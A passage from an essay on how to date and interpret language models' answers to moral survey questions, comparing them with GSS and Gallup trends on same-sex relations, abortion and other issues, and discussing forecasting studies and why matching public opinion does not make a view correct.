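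A model that resembled them would match the public of 2016 on same-sex relations but the public of about 2020 on guns, while a model that resembled the average American of 2016 would match the 2016 public on both. A 3-point gap is too small to rely on, because rewording a prompt can change a model's answer by more than that. Researchers would need to choose many such questions before seeing the model's answers.

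### When a trend reverses

US acceptance of same-sex relations has recently fallen back to earlier levels, so even a researcher who knew that a model reflected the whole US public might not be able to date its views. Acceptance in Gallup's polls peaked at 71 percent in 2022, dropped to 64 percent in 2023 and was 62 percent in 2026. An acceptance rate of 64 percent fits both the late 2010s and the mid-2020s.

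The fall is probably real, since four polls in a row have been well below the peak. The GSS also recorded a decline. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) compares several GSS questions.

| GSS answer | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations "not wrong at all" | 57% | 62% | 61% | 55% |
| Premarital sex "not wrong at all" | 62% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
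| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 50% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

Ghenis suggests that part of the GSS decline may come from the survey's move to the web, where people may be more candid about sensitive subjects. But acceptance was highest in 2021, the round that relied most on the web. Gallup was still interviewing by telephone in 2026, so a move to the web can't explain its results.

The two surveys differ on who changed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) attributes most of the fall to Republicans, whose acceptance has dropped 21 points since 2022, to a level last seen between 2005 and 2014. Democrats barely changed. In the GSS, every age group became less accepting between 2021 and 2024, and acceptance fell from 79 to 69 percent among people aged 18 to 29. The public's average now resembles that of the late 2010s, but the parties are further apart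 than they were then.

A second question can sometimes settle the date. A model that puts 56 percent on "not wrong at all" fits 2018 and 2024 equally well. 2024 fits better if the model also puts 60 percent on legal abortion for any reason, and 2018 fits better if it puts 50 percent. This method may stop working soon, because views on abortion may be reversing too. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who call abortion morally acceptable fell from 54 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026.

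### Predicting surveys from held-out years

If models could predict opinion in years they had never seen, researchers might be able to date answers that fall outside the existing surveys. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), an early study, attempted an easier task. It trained language models on the answers of 68,846 people to 3,110 GSS questions between 1972 and 2021. The best model, based on Alpaca 7B, received separate sets of numbers for the question, the respondent's beliefs and the survey year, so it did not have to infer the era and the person from one answer.

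The researchers then hid all the answers to a question from some years and had the model fill them in. It scored an AUC of 0.86, meaning it had an 86 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen "yes" answer above a randomly chosen "no". Guessing would score 0.5. When the model had never seen anyone's answers to a question, its AUC fell to 0.73, and only about 12 percent of its estimates of public opinion were within 3 points of the real figure. The method works well for filling gaps in a series but much less well for new questions, and this experiment didn't test how well it predicts future answers.

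Ghenis tested this in a preprint from February 2026. In the larger experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received survey results up to 2010 and predicted the 2024 results for 16 questions. Ghenis reports an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change since 2010. Ghenis also writes that the model got the direction of change right for 15 of the 16 questions, but the preprint's table shows two wrong.

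The model's training text ran to September 2021, so it could have contained GSS results from after 2010. This doesn't seem to have helped much. On the five questions with published 2018 figures, the model's average error was 9.8 points, while repeating the 2018 result would have given an average error of 4.6 points.

A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose October 2023 training cutoff came before interviews for the 2024 GSS began. Ghenis gave the model figures for acceptance of same-sex relations up to 2021, when acceptance was 62 percent. It predicted 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 72, but the actual figure was 54.7 percent. Assuming no change since 2021 would have roughly halved the error. GPT-4o did better on support for legalising marijuana, predicting 73 percent when the result was 68.5 percent.

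Two questions are too few to show how well models forecast in general, but the failed prediction illustrates how era and population can be confused. GPT-4o predicted 69 percent for the whole public in 2024, which was the actual share among people aged 18 to 29 that year. A researcher who hadn't seen the prompt could easily mistake this inaccurate forecast of national opinion for an accurate report of young people's views.

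### Answers beyond any surveyed year

Some models give more liberal answers than the public has given in any survey. Because models can be matched only to existing surveys, the closest survey year for these models is the most accepting one on record. The same limit also biases measured lag.

Assigning such an answer to a future year requires a forecast, and forecasts can differ by decades. Suppose a model puts 80 percent on "not wrong at all". The share of people giving that answer rose from 42 percent in 2010 to 62 percent in 2021, excluding "don't know" answers, and a straight line through those figures reaches 80 percent in about 2031. Ghenis's long-range GPT-4o forecast, made after the 2024 survey, doesn't reach 80 percent until 2100. Yet among people aged 18 to 29, 79 percent already gave that answer in 2021.

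Ghenis also suggests that today's high earners may indicate what the average person would think if AI made everyone richer. In 2024, 67 percent of people in the highest quarter by income accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43 percent in the lowest. Ghenis acknowledges that this correlation doesn't show that income causes the difference. High earners are also more likely to be graduates, for example. Using a group's views to predict those of a later public assumes that the public will come to share them, which a match between the two can't show.

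### Ahead of the public or simply unlike it

A model is ahead of the public only if the public later moves towards its answers, which nobody can know at the time. For example, in Gallup's 2013 results, Wilke and Saad found that young adults were much more accepting of pornography and sex between teenagers than older people, and said these might become more widely accepted. But in 2026 a majority still considered both morally wrong. Young people had also turned against medical testing on animals by 2013, and the public later moved in their direction on that issue.

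Researchers could test whether a model is ahead by recording its answers to many questions and waiting for later surveys. For each question, they would calculate:

gap = model's answer − public's answer now

later change = public's answer in a future year − public's answer now

If the model is ahead of the public, public opinion should tend to rise where the gap is positive and fall where it is negative. The gap should not predict the change in opinion if the model is merely different from the public.

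Errors in today's survey will make the gap and the later change correlated even if the model's answers contain no information about where opinion is heading, because both are calculated by subtracting that survey. If it happens to overstate public support, both come out too low, and the reverse happens if it understates support. Using one survey to calculate the gap and a separate one from the same year to calculate the change would avoid this.

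As in a comparison of model versions, the questions should include some on which opinion becomes more conservative. The model's answers should also predict changes in opinion better than the answers of graduates or young people do. If they do no better, the simpler conclusion is that the model resembles one of those groups. Passing this test would show only that the model was ahead of public opinion on the questions tested and over the years covered.

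### Answers near the midpoint

An answer close to 50 percent has at least three explanations. The model may reflect a public in the middle of a moral shift, such as Americans in 2009 or 2010 in Gallup's series on same-sex relations. It may be averaging the views of two present-day groups. In 2026, 81 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans accepted same-sex relations, which averages to 58 percent, the same as the whole public in 2014. Or the model may be giving a neutral answer, perhaps because of its developer's guidelines.

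A question with only two options can't distinguish these cases, but the four-option GSS question can help. In 2010, 44 percent of Americans said "always wrong", 41 percent said "not wrong at all", and only 11 percent chose one of the two options in between. The table compares these answers with those of three invented models. Each model's average answer is exactly in the middle of the scale, and the public's average was almost the same.

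| Model | Always wrong | Almost always wrong | Wrong only sometimes | Not wrong at all | Distance from the public in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Moderate | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.30 |

Only the divided model resembles Americans of that time. Its division could reflect either a shift in progress or a stable disagreement, because a public can be split into two camps while its views are changing. Downey's *Political alignment and beliefs about homosexuality* shows that as the share of people answering "always wrong" fell, almost all of the decline was matched by a rise in "not wrong at all". The middle options were never popular, so the typical American didn't pass through a moderate view.

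Researchers can identify a neutral model by looking at questions on which the public was not evenly split. In the 2010 GSS, 44 percent of respondents supported legal abortion for any reason, 48 percent supported legal marijuana, 74 percent supported gun permits and 32 percent opposed the death penalty. A model that gave 50 percent on everything would come within 6 points of the public on the first two questions, but would be off by 24 points on guns and 18 on the death penalty. A model that matched the public of 2010 would be close on all four.

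### Why matching opinion doesn't make a view correct

Even if a model's moral views perfectly matched those of a known group in a known year, the match would show only that those people held the views. In Gallup's polls, 53 percent of Americans called same-sex relations morally wrong in 2001, and 52 percent called them acceptable in 2010. If majority opinion determined what is right, the same conduct would have gone from wrong to acceptable in nine years because more people approved of it. Two models that perfectly matched the 2001 and 2010 publics, respectively, would give opposite majority verdicts, so how accurately a model reflects opinion can't settle which verdict is right.

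Moral relativists, who hold that moral claims are true only relative to a society, might accept that the answer changed. But they would still have to say which society's views count and whether a country, a party or a generation qualifies as a society, and the survey results don't establish either.

People can learn from experience and debate, but that doesn't make every later view better. Support for laws against interracial marriage had fallen below 10 percent by 2002, and few people now regard that decline as a mistake. The reasons for considering it an improvement concern how the laws treated people, not the date or the size of the majority. If later opinion were always better, the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations since 2022 would count as moral progress, and so would any future recovery.

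Ghenis proposes using forecasts of human values to help decide how AI systems should behave, but warns that a prediction has no moral authority. Even a correct forecast that most people will come to approve of something would not by itself justify building a model that approves of it now.

Some theorists think developers should look for fair principles that people who disagree can accept, rather than try to establish which moral views are true. Surveys are more useful for the first task than the second, because they can show whose views a model's answers leave out. But deciding what would be fair to those people still requires a moral argument.
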